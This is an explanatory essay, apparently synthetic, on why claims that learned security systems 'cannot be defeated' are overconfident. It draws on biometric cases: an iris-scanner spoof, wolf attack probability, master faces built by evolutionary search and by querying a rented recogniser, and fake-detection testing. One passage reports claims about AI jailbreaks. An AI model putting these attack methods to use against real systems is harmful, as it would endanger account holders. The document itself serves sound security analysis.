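# Overconfidence in security claims about learned systems: how to reason about attacks that have not yet been found

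## What it means to say that a system cannot be defeated

A security claim about a learned system, such as a face scanner, a fingerprint reader or an AI safeguard, is a statement about how the system will respond when someone tries to get past it. In the strongest claim, the maker says that nobody can. This is overconfident if the maker is more certain than the evidence allows, even if the product never fails. A critic who has watched one scanner fail may likewise be far too sure that every scanner is worthless. Both mistakes arise because nobody knows how the system would respond to every input it could receive.

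Companies make strong claims of this kind in ordinary marketing. On 30 March 2017, shortly before its Galaxy S8 phone went on sale with an iris scanner, Samsung (2017) told customers that iris patterns are "almost impossible to replicate". On 23 May the Chaos Computer Club (2017), a German association of hackers, announced that its members had unlocked the phone with a dummy eye made from a printed photograph of the owner's iris with a contact lens on top. Samsung replied, in a statement included in Android Authority's *Watch a group of hackers trick Galaxy S8’s iris scanner* (2017), that the scanner had undergone "rigorous testing" and that its developers had meant it to stop attempts with images of an iris. In a help page last updated in October 2020, *How to register Iris for Iris recognition on lock screen*, Samsung still describes irises as "virtually impossible to replicate".

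A claim that a system cannot be defeated can be challenged even if nobody has demonstrated an attack. IntelliVision, a Californian company whose face recognition software is used in home security systems, advertised on its website that its technology "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, challenged this and other statements. Its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, alleges that the company's testing was not sufficient for so unqualified a claim. It does not allege that anyone had fooled the software with a photo or video. The FTC's final order, which Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) dates to January 2025, forbids the company to advertise how well it detects fakes unless it has competent and reliable testing to rely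 on. Such testing can support a statement about which fakes failed and how often, but whether any amount of it could support "cannot be fooled" depends on how these systems work.

### How a learned system reaches a decision

A learned system acquires its behavior by training on examples, whereas an older kind of program follows rules that someone wrote. To build a face matcher, for instance, developers start with a mathematical function that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They collect photographs of people whose identity they know, then run a procedure that gradually changes the parameters until the function gives the right answer on most of the photographs. Companies build the filters that block dangerous requests to a chatbot in much the same way, using text instead of photographs.

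Once training ends, the system's parameters determine its response to every input it could receive. The full list of possible inputs and their responses is its input-output map. Nobody has ever written out this map for a learned system of any substantial size.

A biometric check, which verifies a person's identity from their body or behaviour, starts with a sensor that turns the body into numbers for the learned part to process. The Galaxy S8, for example, lit the eye with an infrared lamp and photographed it with a dedicated camera. For faces, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the usual next steps. Software finds the face in the picture, shifts and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions, and evens out differences in pose and lighting. A neural network then reduces the picture to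 a much shorter list of numbers, called features. It is trained to make these similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of two people. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) rebuilt one face system for their security study, *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, and its list has 512 entries.

When a user enrols, the system stores the features as a template. On each later attempt it extracts features afresh, compares them with the template and computes a similarity score. It cannot insist on an exact match, because no two pictures of a face or an eye come out identical. So the developers choose a threshold, and the system accepts any attempt that scores above it. (Some systems, including those that Zhao and colleagues studied, have no explicit comparison with a template. Their developers train a separate accept-or-reject classifier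 for each user, on samples from that user and from other people.)

Any choice of threshold produces two kinds of error. A false reject occurs when the system turns the rightful user away, and a false accept when it lets in another person under that user's name. A stricter threshold means more false rejects and fewer false accepts. Testers typically measure the false accept rate by taking samples from many ordinary people and counting how often the system accepts one person as another. Everyone in such a test is a zero-effort impostor, someone who presents their own unaltered body to the sensor under another person's name, without a mask or a photograph. As Zhao and colleagues point out, reading the resulting rate as an attacker's chance of success assumes that the attacker is a human being who uses the same camera or touchscreen as everyone else. Even manufacturers make this mistake. On a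 help page for the larger model of the S8, Samsung explained the false accept rate as the possibility that the phone takes a fake iris for the registered one, although a test with zero-effort impostors contains no fake irises.

### A key and a face

The matcher can be compared with a lock that opens only for a secret 128-bit key, a random string of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3.4 × 10^38. The lock checks for an exact match, so its designer knows without trying any keys that it accepts one string and rejects the rest. The designer can therefore calculate a guesser's chance of success. Someone who tried a billion billion keys per second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. The chance is not zero, since the first guess could be right, and the calculation doesn't cover a thief who finds the key on a slip of paper.

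A small colour photograph, 60 pixels by 60, has 3,600 pixels, each with three colour values of one byte. That makes 10,800 bytes, the 10.8 kilobytes that Zhao and colleagues give for an uncompressed image of this size. A byte can take 256 values, so there are 256^10,800 possible images, or roughly 10^26,009. A tester who ran a billion of them through the matcher would have covered one part in 10^26,000. Real systems often use larger pictures; the face system in the study works on 160 by 160 pixels.

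Nobody could try all the 128-bit keys, or all the matcher's possible inputs, but the lock's designer knows its rule and can reason from it to inputs that no one has tried. The matcher's rule is spread over its parameters, and Zhao and colleagues remark that the accepted and rejected regions of such a classifier can be so complex that they are hard to work out analytically even when every parameter is known. They used sampling instead, feeding each classifier a million random feature lists and counting how many it accepted.

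Training penalises wrong answers only on the examples it has, so where there are no examples it does little to determine whether the classifier accepts or rejects an input. Such gaps are ordinary. When the same researchers divided the range of a single face feature into 100 equal bins, samples from the target user and ten other people together left 24 bins empty. The classifier still gives an answer for a face whose feature falls into one of those bins, even though no example in that set pushed the answer towards "reject".

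There are 10^26,009 possible pictures, so testing them one at a time will never settle whether a given matcher accepts strange images. This doesn't prove that it does. Almost all of the pictures look like the static on an untuned television, and a good matcher might reject every one of those.

### Which attacker, and what the attacker knows

Taken literally, the claim that no input can get past the check is false of every working biometric system. An eye scanner, for example, must accept the signal its owner's eye produces, so it would also accept a device that reproduced that signal perfectly. A sensible claim must be limited to the inputs that a particular attacker could produce. Security engineers describe that attacker in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend.

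Zhao and colleagues give a clear threat model. Their attacker wants the system to accept an input as coming from one chosen user. The attacker knows that user's account name, how many features the system uses and the range of values each may take, but has never seen a sample from the user and need not know whether the system reads faces or voices. The attacker can bypass the camera and submit numbers directly to the software, and learns only whether each input was accepted or rejected. The attacker's effort is naturally measured by the number of attempts. Changing any of these assumptions can change the verdict on the same product. The Chaos Computer Club conceded that the Samsung Galaxy S8's iris scanner might be barely good enough against complete strangers, but said that anyone with a suitable photo of the owner could easily unlock the phone.

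If a security claim has no threat model, buyers must guess which attacks it covers. In November 2018, eyeDisk (2018) announced an "unhackable" USB drive with an iris lock and promised "absolute security". *Iris biometrics-protected USB flash drive blows past Kickstarter goal in 2 days*, from Biometric Update, reports an advertised false accept rate below 0.0001 percent, or one in a million. eyeDisk also wrote on its campaign page that nobody could hack the drive even with a copy of the owner's iris pattern. The security consultant David Lodge bought one and described his tests in *eyeDisk. Hacking the unhackable. Again* (Lodge, 2019). The lock resisted his simple attempts with his children's eyes and a photo of his own, although it also recognised him only about two times in three. He then examined how the drive communicated with the computer and found that it exposed the unlocking password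 in readable form. An attacker could therefore bypass the iris lock, and a low false accept rate, even if the lock had one, gave no protection against that.

In a threat model, cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the whole design and lacks only the key. This is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher must stay secure even after the enemy has captured the equipment and learned how it works. Designs leak when employees change jobs or when buyers take products apart, as Lodge did. An owner can replace a stolen key in a minute, but replacing a stolen design means building a new product.

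The principle is more contentious for learned systems. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's parameters and defences, and black-box if not. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box attackers are realistic, because developers seldom release their parameters and may already have trained the model against such attacks. That may well be true of most attackers today, but the survey also describes how attackers usually manage without the parameters, which is to build the attack against a different model and hope it works on the target too. Biometric checks also have a weakness that the 128-bit lock does not. The principle lets the defender reveal the design because the key stays secret. But faces are public, and anyone with a good enough camera can capture an iris, so a face or iris system whose design is known may have little left to keep secret. Assuming that attackers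 know everything can also make defenders too pessimistic, because a system that fails under that assumption may hold up for years against the attackers it actually faces.

### Three claims inside "zero chance"

Even when the attacker is specified, someone who says a system has no chance of being defeated could mean any of three things: no working attack exists, nobody will find one, or nobody who finds one will be able to deliver it to a real target. People switch between these claims in conversation, but each needs quite different evidence.

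The existence claim covers all the inputs within the attacker's reach, so a single success refutes it. To establish it, a developer would need either the kind of knowledge that the designer of the 128-bit lock has or a mathematical proof that covers all those inputs. A test covers the inputs that the testers tried. With some statistics and care in choosing those inputs, it can also support some conclusions about others drawn in the same way, but an attacker need not draw them that way. Whatever iris images Samsung used in its rigorous testing, the finished scanner evidently could not stop the combination of a print and a contact lens.

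The claim that nobody will find an attack is a forecast about people. The evidence for it is the record of past searches, including who looked, with what skill and access, for how long, and whether they had a reason to report what they found. Simon Willison, a software developer, notes on his weblog that the AI company Anthropic continues to say that nobody has found a "universal jailbreak" against its model Claude Mythos. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal one does so across many kinds of request. Anthropic's statement is about what has been found so far, so it could be true even if such an input exists. There is some reason for caution, since Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that every leading model remained open to jailbreaks of some kind. A claim that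 nobody has found an attack can also become outdated. For the S8 scanner, the club's announcement came 54 days after Samsung's assurance.

Delivery depends on what the equipment costs, whether the attacker can get at the device, how many attempts the system allows and whether a guard is watching. Samsung shifted its defence to delivery after the dummy eye attack. A spokesperson quoted by BGR said it was hard to see the attack happening in real life, because the attacker would need a camera that captures infrared light, a picture of the owner's iris and the owner's phone. The Chaos Computer Club had already said that an ordinary digital camera in night-shot mode would do and that the phone had been by far the most expensive item. Samsung's argument carries some weight if the attacker is a pickpocket on a train, but much less if the attacker is a spouse or colleague, who may have no trouble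 getting both the picture and the phone.

It is also a different assurance from the one in March. "Almost impossible to replicate" was about whether a copy of an iris could exist, while "hard to see in real life" implies that the copy exists and works. The later claim still has some value, because obstacles to carrying out an attack can protect people even when the attack is public knowledge. The S8 had one such obstacle, which Samsung's marketing barely mentioned. After a restart or more than 24 hours without use, the phone required a PIN, pattern or password, so even a perfect copy of the owner's iris would not have been enough to unlock it.

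## Why a low false accept rate does not limit an attacker

A false accept rate is an average over zero-effort impostors, who present only their own biometric traits. An attacker can search for the input that works best, which may succeed thousands of times more often than a typical one.

### An average and a maximum

Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems*, put this difference into formulas. They consider a system that stores a template for each of n users. The system accepts a sample under a user's name if the distance from the sample's features to that user's template is below a threshold. Because samples vary, each pairing of a sample with a name has a probability of acceptance, written P below.

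The false accept rate, FAR, is an average over all pairs of different users:

FAR = average of P(system accepts user u as user v), over all u ≠ v

Any single sample w also has an acceptance rate of its own, which is the chance that the system accepts w under a name drawn at random from all the users:

AR(w) = average of P(system accepts w as user v), over all v

The average acceptance rate, AR, is the mean of AR(w) over the users' own samples. The wolf attack probability, WAP, which Une, Otsuka and Imai had proposed in 2007, is a maximum:

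WAP = largest AR(w), over all possible samples w

Besides people, the possible samples include synthetic images, moulded fingers and anything else that someone could get the system to process.

These quantities come in a fixed order, FAR ≤ AR ≤ WAP, on one mild condition. Suppose a user claims a name drawn at random. With probability 1/n the name is their own, and the system accepts them with probability 1 − FRR, where FRR is the false reject rate. Otherwise the name belongs to someone else, and the system accepts them at the rate FAR. Therefore

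AR = (1/n)(1 − FRR) + (1 − 1/n) FAR

and subtracting FAR from both sides gives

AR − FAR = (1/n)(1 − FRR − FAR)

The right-hand side is zero or more when FAR ≤ 1 − FRR, meaning the system accepts rightful users at least as often as impostors, as any useful scanner does. The other inequality, AR ≤ WAP, always holds, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it and WAP is the maximum over a set of samples that includes the users' own.

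The false accept rate is therefore a lower bound on the best attacker's chance of success, and buyers who read it as an upper bound are mistaken. The upper bound for a single attempt is the wolf attack probability (WAP), at least for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's body. A wolf is a sample w whose acceptance rate, AR(w), is above the average AR. The word comes from an older classification of people who use biometric systems, in which goats are hard to recognise, lambs are easy to impersonate and wolves are good at impersonating others. Une, Otsuka and Imai extended it to inputs that don't come from a person.

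An attacker's best input can succeed far more often than the average input. Suppose a system has 1,000 users, and impostors draw their inputs from a list of 10,000, all equally likely. One input matches 200 of the users, and the other 9,999 match nobody. The system accepts 200 of the ten million combinations of input and user, so its false accept rate is 2 in 100,000. An attacker who knows the one good input gets in as a random user 20 percent of the time, which is 10,000 times the false accept rate. A tester who tried 10,000 random combinations would have about an 82 percent chance of seeing no false accepts.

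If N inputs are equally likely, the best one for an attacker can succeed up to N times as often as the average input, as it does in the example. This limits an attacker somewhat when there are 10,000 inputs, but not when there are 10^26,009, the number of possible pictures of 60 by 60 pixels. The false accept rate also averages only over inputs that human bodies produce. A synthetic face could therefore match every user, making it what Inuma and colleagues call a universal wolf, without changing the false accept rate.

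### What complete knowledge would buy

Theorem 1 of the same paper, by Inuma and colleagues, shows that a designer with complete knowledge of the distance distribution for every input can build a matcher that keeps the wolf attack probability (WAP) below any chosen level. The designer first chooses a ceiling δ, say one in a million. For each feature list s that the system could extract, the designer works out what share of the users' templates lies within any given distance of s. The designer then gives s its own threshold, as large as possible while the share of templates inside it stays below δ. Whatever an attacker presents, the system will turn it into some list s, and that list will match a share of users below δ. This is true even of the attacker's best input, so WAP is below δ.

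Most matchers use one threshold for all inputs, which assumes that templates are spread around every input in the same way. Where templates crowd together, a fixed threshold lets one input match many of them, so the matcher in the theorem tightens its threshold there. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the threshold for an input s is the mean distance from s plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Every input then has exactly the same acceptance rate, so there are no wolves.

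John Daugman's iris matcher offers a partial defense by adjusting the threshold according to how many bits of the iris code are available for comparison, but it treats the bits as independent and equally informative. Inuma and colleagues object that real bits are neither. An attacker with better information about the distributions could therefore look for an input that is accepted much more often than average.

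Their objection applies to any designer whose knowledge has gaps. The only premise in the proof of Theorem 1 is that the designer knows the distribution around every possible list, and without it the proof gives no bound. The designer sets good thresholds where the estimates of these distributions are good, but the attacker looks for lists where they are worst. To get all the estimates, the designer would have to collect enough templates from every user and then work through every possible list. A face system whose features take up 512 bytes has 256^512 possible lists, or about 10^1,233. Inuma and colleagues expect more accurate estimates to give a lower WAP, so rough estimates still help, but a designer who has only rough estimates doesn't know how low the WAP is.

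The theorem also does not limit how often a scanner rejects legitimate users. A scanner that rejected everyone would satisfy it, and where templates are close together, a strict threshold may reject the rightful user too.

The wolf attack probability (WAP) does not cover every attacker. It is defined for one who knows the algorithms fully but has no information about the victim's eye, finger or face. The Chaos Computer Club worked from a photograph of the owner's iris, so a low WAP would not have protected against its dummy eye. WAP also leaves out insiders. Some systems scramble each template with a random number, called a seed, so that a stolen template is less useful. Gernot and Lacharme (2021), in *Biometric Masterkeys*, showed that someone who chooses the seeds during enrolment can make one feature list of their choice match every template in the database.

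WAP also measures only a single attempt with a single input, but some attackers learn from each attempt. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) describes what it presents as the first attack to reconstruct a protected template from only the system's accept and reject decisions. Adding a model of what faces look like cut the number of queries the attack needed by over 80 percent. A limit on attempts hinders this attacker, but it would do little against one who already has a strong wolf and may need only one attempt.

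### Random inputs

An attacker may not even have to search. A user's acceptance region is the set of all inputs that the system accepts as that user, including inputs that no person could produce. If every feature takes a value between 0 and 1, the volume of this region is the chance that the system accepts a random list of features. Zhao and colleagues asked how large that volume is in practice, and whether a low error rate keeps it small.

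In principle, a classifier with a low false accept rate can still accept a large share of random inputs. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single feature, where all the target user's samples fall below 0.5 and everyone else's fall above it. A classifier that draws its boundary at 0.5 makes no errors on these samples, yet it accepts half of all numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their Proposition 3.1 shows more generally that there are datasets and classifiers with zero false accepts, zero false rejects and an acceptance region of more than zero volume. The proof takes data that a flat boundary can separate and uses a simple learning algorithm to find such a boundary. The boundary cuts the space of possible inputs in two, and the accepted side must have some volume because it contains at least one of the user's samples. A second proposition raises the volume to at least one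 half. Both results show only that such cases exist, and Zhao and colleagues concede that the examples behind them are contrived.

To see whether the problem occurs with real data, the researchers rebuilt four kinds of biometric check, based on face, voice, gait and touchscreen swipes. They trained four kinds of classifier for each, for a total of 16 configurations. Two were support vector machines, one linear and one radial, which place the boundary between the user and non-users as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The boundary is flat in the linear version and curved in the radial one. The other classifiers were a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a deep neural network. In 9 of the 16 configurations, the system accepted random feature lists more often than it accepted other people.

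The table gives their results for the four face systems. The error rate is the false accept rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are about equally common. "Noise" refers to a repair described below.

| Classifier | Error rate | Random feature lists accepted | Random images accepted | Feature lists accepted after noise | Images accepted after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
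| Linear support vector machine | 5% | 15% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Radial support vector machine | 4% | 1% | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Random forest | 3% | 78% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Deep neural network | 9.5% | 10% | 10% | 4% | 6% |

The random forest had the lowest error rate of the four and by far the largest acceptance region. An attacker who fed it random lists would need fewer than two attempts on average to get in. The researchers estimate that a user's own samples fill about 6 × 10^-98 of the space of face features, so practically nothing in the acceptance region resembled the user or anyone else in the data.

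The 78 percent applies only to an attacker who can bypass the camera and the feature extraction and submit a list of numbers directly. When Zhao and colleagues gave the same system random pictures, it accepted 2 percent, slightly below its error rate. The radial machine, by contrast, was much weaker against pictures than against lists. Someone who knew only the error rates could not have predicted either result.

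System-wide averages can also hide one badly protected user. The random forest for voices accepted only 1 percent of random lists on average, but it accepted nearly all of them for one of its 118 users. A test with synthetic data suggests that this can happen when one user's samples vary more than everyone else's. As that user's samples were made more variable, their acceptance region grew towards filling the whole space, while the system's averages hardly changed.

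As a fairly simple remedy, Zhao and colleagues generated artificial feature lists for each user, drawing each value from a probability distribution that depended on the user's own average. They added these lists to the training examples with the label "reject", so that training penalized the classifier for accepting regions that contained no real examples. The random forest for faces went from accepting 78 percent of random lists to accepting practically none, and its error rate stayed at 3 percent. In 13 of the 16 configurations, the error rate stayed the same or improved. The researchers write in one place that the acceptance region ended up below the error rate in 15 configurations, and in another that it did so in all 16. Their table of results supports 14, with the linear machines for faces and voices as the exceptions.

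The noise helped much less against random pictures (last column of the table), because their features occupy a tiny part of the space that the noise almost never reached. The researchers then added the features of random pictures to the "reject" examples, and acceptance fell to 3 percent or less in every system they tested this way. The repair works, but it had to be made separately for each kind of input that someone had thought of. The acceptance rate is also still an average, now over random inputs instead of ordinary people. A region that fills a billionth of the space would rarely show up among a million random lists, but a good search method might find it.

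Some systems are not open to this attack. Zhao and colleagues also used data from 50 simulated users to test a matcher that scores each sample by its similarity to a stored template. It accepted almost no random lists, although its error rate on those users was higher than that of the trained classifiers. Many leading face recognisers compare templates in this way, so an attacker has to find where many people's templates lie close together.

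### Master prints and master faces

The search for such places began with fingerprints. Phone fingerprint sensors are often too small to capture a whole fingertip, so phones compare partial prints, which contain less information. Roy and colleagues found partial prints that match many people and called them MasterPrints. Later work used neural networks to generate prints that match more people.

Gernot and Lacharme ran a related experiment on a public fingerprint database of 100 people. Their attacker knows the stored templates and the seeds, and searches for a single feature list that matches as many people as possible. A genetic algorithm starts with 200 candidate lists, keeps the best, combines and mutates them, and repeats this 500 times. At a loose threshold, where the false match rate (the false accept rate for a single comparison) was 12.9 percent, the best list matched 64 of the 100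 people. At a strict threshold, where the false match rate was 0.1 percent, the best list still matched 11. The false match rate, which is an average, fell about 130-fold, while the best list's success fell only about sixfold. This was an easy target, since the matcher was poor and the attacker searched and scored on the same 100 people, but it shows that lowering the false match rate need not reduce an attacker's best result by the same factor.

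Faces are also vulnerable to this kind of attack. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) used a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic portrait. They generated 22 portraits at a time, scored each by its average similarity to all the faces in a database, and used an evolutionary algorithm to improve the lists over 1,000 rounds. One resulting face matched 34.7 percent of the people in a test set, on a recogniser that ordinarily matched 3.3 percent of impostors. They suspect that such master faces exist because recognisers place some groups of people too close together. The training data for several of their recognisers included few children or old people, and many of the master faces looked like boys or elderly men.

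Whether such a face works on a system that its maker has never seen is a separate question. An earlier paper from the same group, *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020), had claimed only that they generalise "in some cases". In the 2021 study, Nguyen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the master face matched more often than ordinary faces did. For faces built with one recogniser and one database, 9 of 12 attacks succeeded when the target used the same recogniser and the same database. When both were different, 1 of 48 did. (Most of the faces they tested as prints or on a laptop screen also beat the normal rate, on systems without any detector for fakes.)

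Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues thought the danger was overstated. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022), they tested the published master faces from Shmelkin and colleagues and from the Nguyen group on six recognisers from 2019 to 2021 and three larger collections of faces. At a false match rate of 0.1 percent, the images matched between 0.01 and 0.31 percent of people, whereas Shmelkin and colleagues had reported that a master face could match 17 to 22 percent of the people in a test set at the same rate. The images' similarity scores looked just like those of ordinary impostors.

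They added a geometric argument. If a recogniser separated all identities perfectly, no two people would lie within the matching distance of each other, and a master face could match only the few who fit around it. With two-dimensional features, the best possible master face would match 12.5 percent of the identities the space can hold, and with three-dimensional features, 7.5 percent. They extrapolated that this share becomes insignificant at the dimensions real recognisers use.

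Both parts of this case have a limit. The researchers tested only old images and built no new ones against the newer recognisers, so they showed that the old faces do not transfer, not that the newer recognisers have no wolves. The geometric argument assumes perfect separation, but an attacker searching for wolves is looking for places where separation fails. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) soon reported much higher numbers again. Ten attack faces, made to impersonate 2,500 people, also covered 57 to 58 percent of another 2,500 people who were not used in making them. This shows transfer to new people, but the dispute was mainly about transfer to new recognisers.

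These experiments are old, and most used recognisers that were already dated at the time. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 researchers generally believed master faces did no better than ordinary impostors against modern systems. The paper accepts that the old faces failed, but describes a way round the transfer problem. Many companies rent a face recogniser from a provider such as Amazon instead of building their own, and they often disclose which one they use, so an attacker can rent the same one.

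The rented service returns a similarity score for any two pictures that a customer submits. The attacker submits many pairs of public photographs and arranges the scores in a matrix S. Since each score reflects the angle between two feature lists, S equals AᵀA, where the columns of A are the feature lists, which the service does not reveal. The attacker can use standard linear algebra to compute a matrix L with LᵀL = S, and L must equal A apart from an unknown rotation. The attacker only needs to know which faces lie close together, and the rotation leaves all the distances between faces unchanged.

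The attacker next chooses a few points, one for each login attempt the target allows, so that as many faces as possible lie near at least one of them. Finding the best choice is computationally hard. But an attacker who lists candidate points and repeatedly takes the one that adds the most new faces is guaranteed to cover at least 63 percent as many faces as the best choice from that list. The attacker then uses more queries to reconstruct a picture for each chosen point, and submits the pictures to the target. Paik and colleagues estimate that the queries cost at most 100 dollars.

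They tested the attack on several open-source recognisers and on systems built on Amazon's service, with 5 to 30 attempts per account. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the attacker succeeded 2 to 8.2 times as often as someone who tried the same number of ordinary faces. At 1 in 100,000, it was 1.75 to 9.5 times as often.

These multiples apply to small numbers. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, someone who tries 30 ordinary faces gets into about 3 accounts in 10,000. Even if the largest multiple applied, the attacker would get into fewer than 3 in 1,000, so a thief who wants one particular account would have little chance of success. But if someone could repeat the attack on a million accounts, it would open nearly 3,000 of them, instead of the 300 that ordinary faces would open. The attack assumes that the target accepts digital pictures, so the results don't cover systems that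 use a camera with a detector for fakes.

The old negative result and the new positive one are compatible, because they concern different attackers. Terhörst and colleagues tested faces built for another recogniser, while Paik and colleagues let the attacker build faces for the recogniser under attack. Neither study measured the wolf attack probability (WAP). A search that finds a wolf shows that the WAP is at least as high as that wolf's success rate, but a search that finds none puts no upper limit on it, since a better method may find one later. On the evidence so far, modern face recognisers seem much harder to attack in this way than those of 2020, but the false match rate still understates what a well-informed attacker can do.

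### The attacker in Apple's figure

Face ID is the face scanner in Apple's phones and tablets. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives the chance that a "random person in the population" could look at someone's iPhone and unlock it as less than 1 in 1,000,000. This figure is a false accept rate for a zero-effort impostor, meaning someone picked at random who looks at the phone with their own face, rather than someone who resembles the owner or has studied the system.

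The figure holds for a single enrolled appearance. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* gives a higher chance of a false accept, as much as 1 in 500,000, for an owner who enrols two. For Touch ID, the fingerprint reader, the chance rises from less than 1 in 50,000 with one finger to as much as 1 in 10,000 with five. These increases are to be expected if each template adds its own acceptance region. Apple also warns that the chance is higher for twins and siblings who look like the owner, and among children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. So some people are more likely than average to be accepted even when they use only their own faces.

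Face ID allows five failed attempts before the device requires a passcode. If a random stranger had the full one-in-a-million chance of success on each attempt, the chance of getting in within five attempts would be at most 5 in a million. We can't calculate a similar limit for an attacker who chooses the input, because we don't have a success rate for a single attempt. Apple says it designed Face ID to protect against masks and similar fakes, but gives no rate for them.

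Apple's *FaceID Security Guide* for the iPhone X, the first phone with Face ID, gave the chance as "approximately 1 in 1,000,000". Apple now writes "less than" instead of "approximately". Neither of the current pages gives the number of people tested or a margin of error, so readers can't tell whether the scanner improved or only the wording changed.

These results do not show that Face ID is weak. The master-face experiments used ordinary photographs, while Face ID compares a depth map as well as an infrared image, so their numbers do not carry over. The published figure is consistent with a wolf attack probability close to one in a million or one many times higher. That figure can reassure an owner who leaves the phone on a train, but an owner worried about a twin should follow Apple's advice and use a passcode.

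## Fakes that were not on the tester's list

Apple publishes no success rate for masks against Face ID, but a laboratory can measure one by making masks and showing them to the scanner. That rate gives no direct information about kinds of fake the laboratory never made.

### How laboratories measure resistance to fakes

In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor an altered body part or a fake, such as a photo, a mask, a moulded finger or the Chaos Computer Club's dummy eye. The attacker usually wants to pass as another person, but may only want to avoid recognition. To stop this, many products add a fake detector, a second learned system that predicts whether the sensor's input comes from a live person.

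An attack species is a class of fakes made by one method, such as printed photos or silicone masks. Testers treat each species separately because a scanner that stops one may accept another. In an early example from 2002, the Japanese cryptographer Tsutomu Matsumoto and his colleagues reported that gelatine fingers had fooled all eleven fingerprint readers they tried. Some sensors that rejected silicone fingers accepted gelatine ones, which hold moisture much as skin does.

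Laboratories usually follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, which defines how to report such tests. The main measures are these:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the detector takes for live people.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live, honest users whom the detector takes for fakes.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostors' fakes, all of one species, that the complete system accepts.

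The first two measure the fake detector alone. The IAPAR is the share of fakes that get past the detector and that the matcher also matches to the victim. A scanner that rejected everyone would have an IAPAR of zero. The 2023 revision of the standard therefore added a measure that combines accepted fakes with rejected genuine users, as Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains.

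Reporting results separately for each species of fake prevents a good average from hiding a total failure. If a scanner stopped nine species completely and always accepted the tenth, it would accept only 10 percent of fakes in a test with equal numbers of each. But the results don't cover any species that the laboratory left out.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2017) limits its classification to "known attack types" and leaves the security of the system as a whole out of scope. The Biometrics Security iTC, a technical group that writes security requirements for biometric products, commented in 2023 that the 2017 edition mainly defines what to report and gives little information about how to carry out the test. Test results therefore depend heavily on which fakes a laboratory chooses and how well it makes them.

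### What certification requires

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies biometric products after tests by laboratories it has accredited. Under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the laboratory tries 14 species, six from an easier group and eight from a harder one, with 15 test subjects. For scanners that unlock a device or an account, the limit on the IAPAR is 15 percent at the two lower levels of certification and 7 percent at the two higher ones. For systems that compare a selfie with an identity document, the limit is 7 percent for any single species and 4 percent for all species combined. A product that accepted eight species 7 percent of the time and never accepted the other six would exactly meet both limits.

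These limits are looser than they may sound, because a device can allow several attempts. If a fake had a 15 percent chance on each attempt and the attempts were independent, it would succeed within five attempts about 56 percent of the time. With a 7 percent chance, it would succeed about 30 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a fake that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. Makers also have an incentive to do better than the limit, so that they don't miss certification through bad luck in the laboratory.

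So a pass means that the product stayed under the limits with the species that the laboratory tried. The list of species also changes. A revision in August 2023 added deepfake videos, so products that passed before then were not tested against them. A companion standard for mobile devices, ISO/IEC (2024), raised its recommended minimum from three species to six. Testing more species makes the test better, but however many are tested, the results don't set a limit on how well an untested one will do.

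iProov (2025), which sells face verification, advertises conformance with ISO/IEC 30107-3 and "0% attack success rate". That rate may be accurate for the test, but a customer could easily take it to cover fakes in general. The FIDO Alliance (2025) is more modest, concluding in its slides that detecting presentation attacks is "still not a solved problem".

Many organisations in the United States refer to the Digital Identity Guidelines from NIST, the federal standards institute. One part, SP 800-63B-4, sets requirements for remote login at three levels of assurance. Its first draft required a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. The second draft of a companion part, which covers remote identity checks, required fake detection with an IAPAR below 0.15, the same 15 percent limit as FIDO's lower levels. The face recognition company FaceTec objected that this requirement did not oblige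 anyone to follow a testing standard such as ISO 30107-3.

The final guidelines, published in 2025, added requirements about injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. In an injection attack, someone bypasses the camera and feeds forged video straight into the software. The ISO/IEC standard excludes these attacks because it covers only what happens at the sensor. A scanner could therefore stop every presentation attack in a test and still have no defence against injected video.

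### Leaving one species out

Researchers can't test a detector on a fake that nobody has thought of, so they use a substitute called leave-one-out testing. They take a dataset with several types of fake, train a detector on all but one type, and test it on the type they withheld. They repeat this for each type and use the average error to estimate how well the detector would work on a new type of fake.

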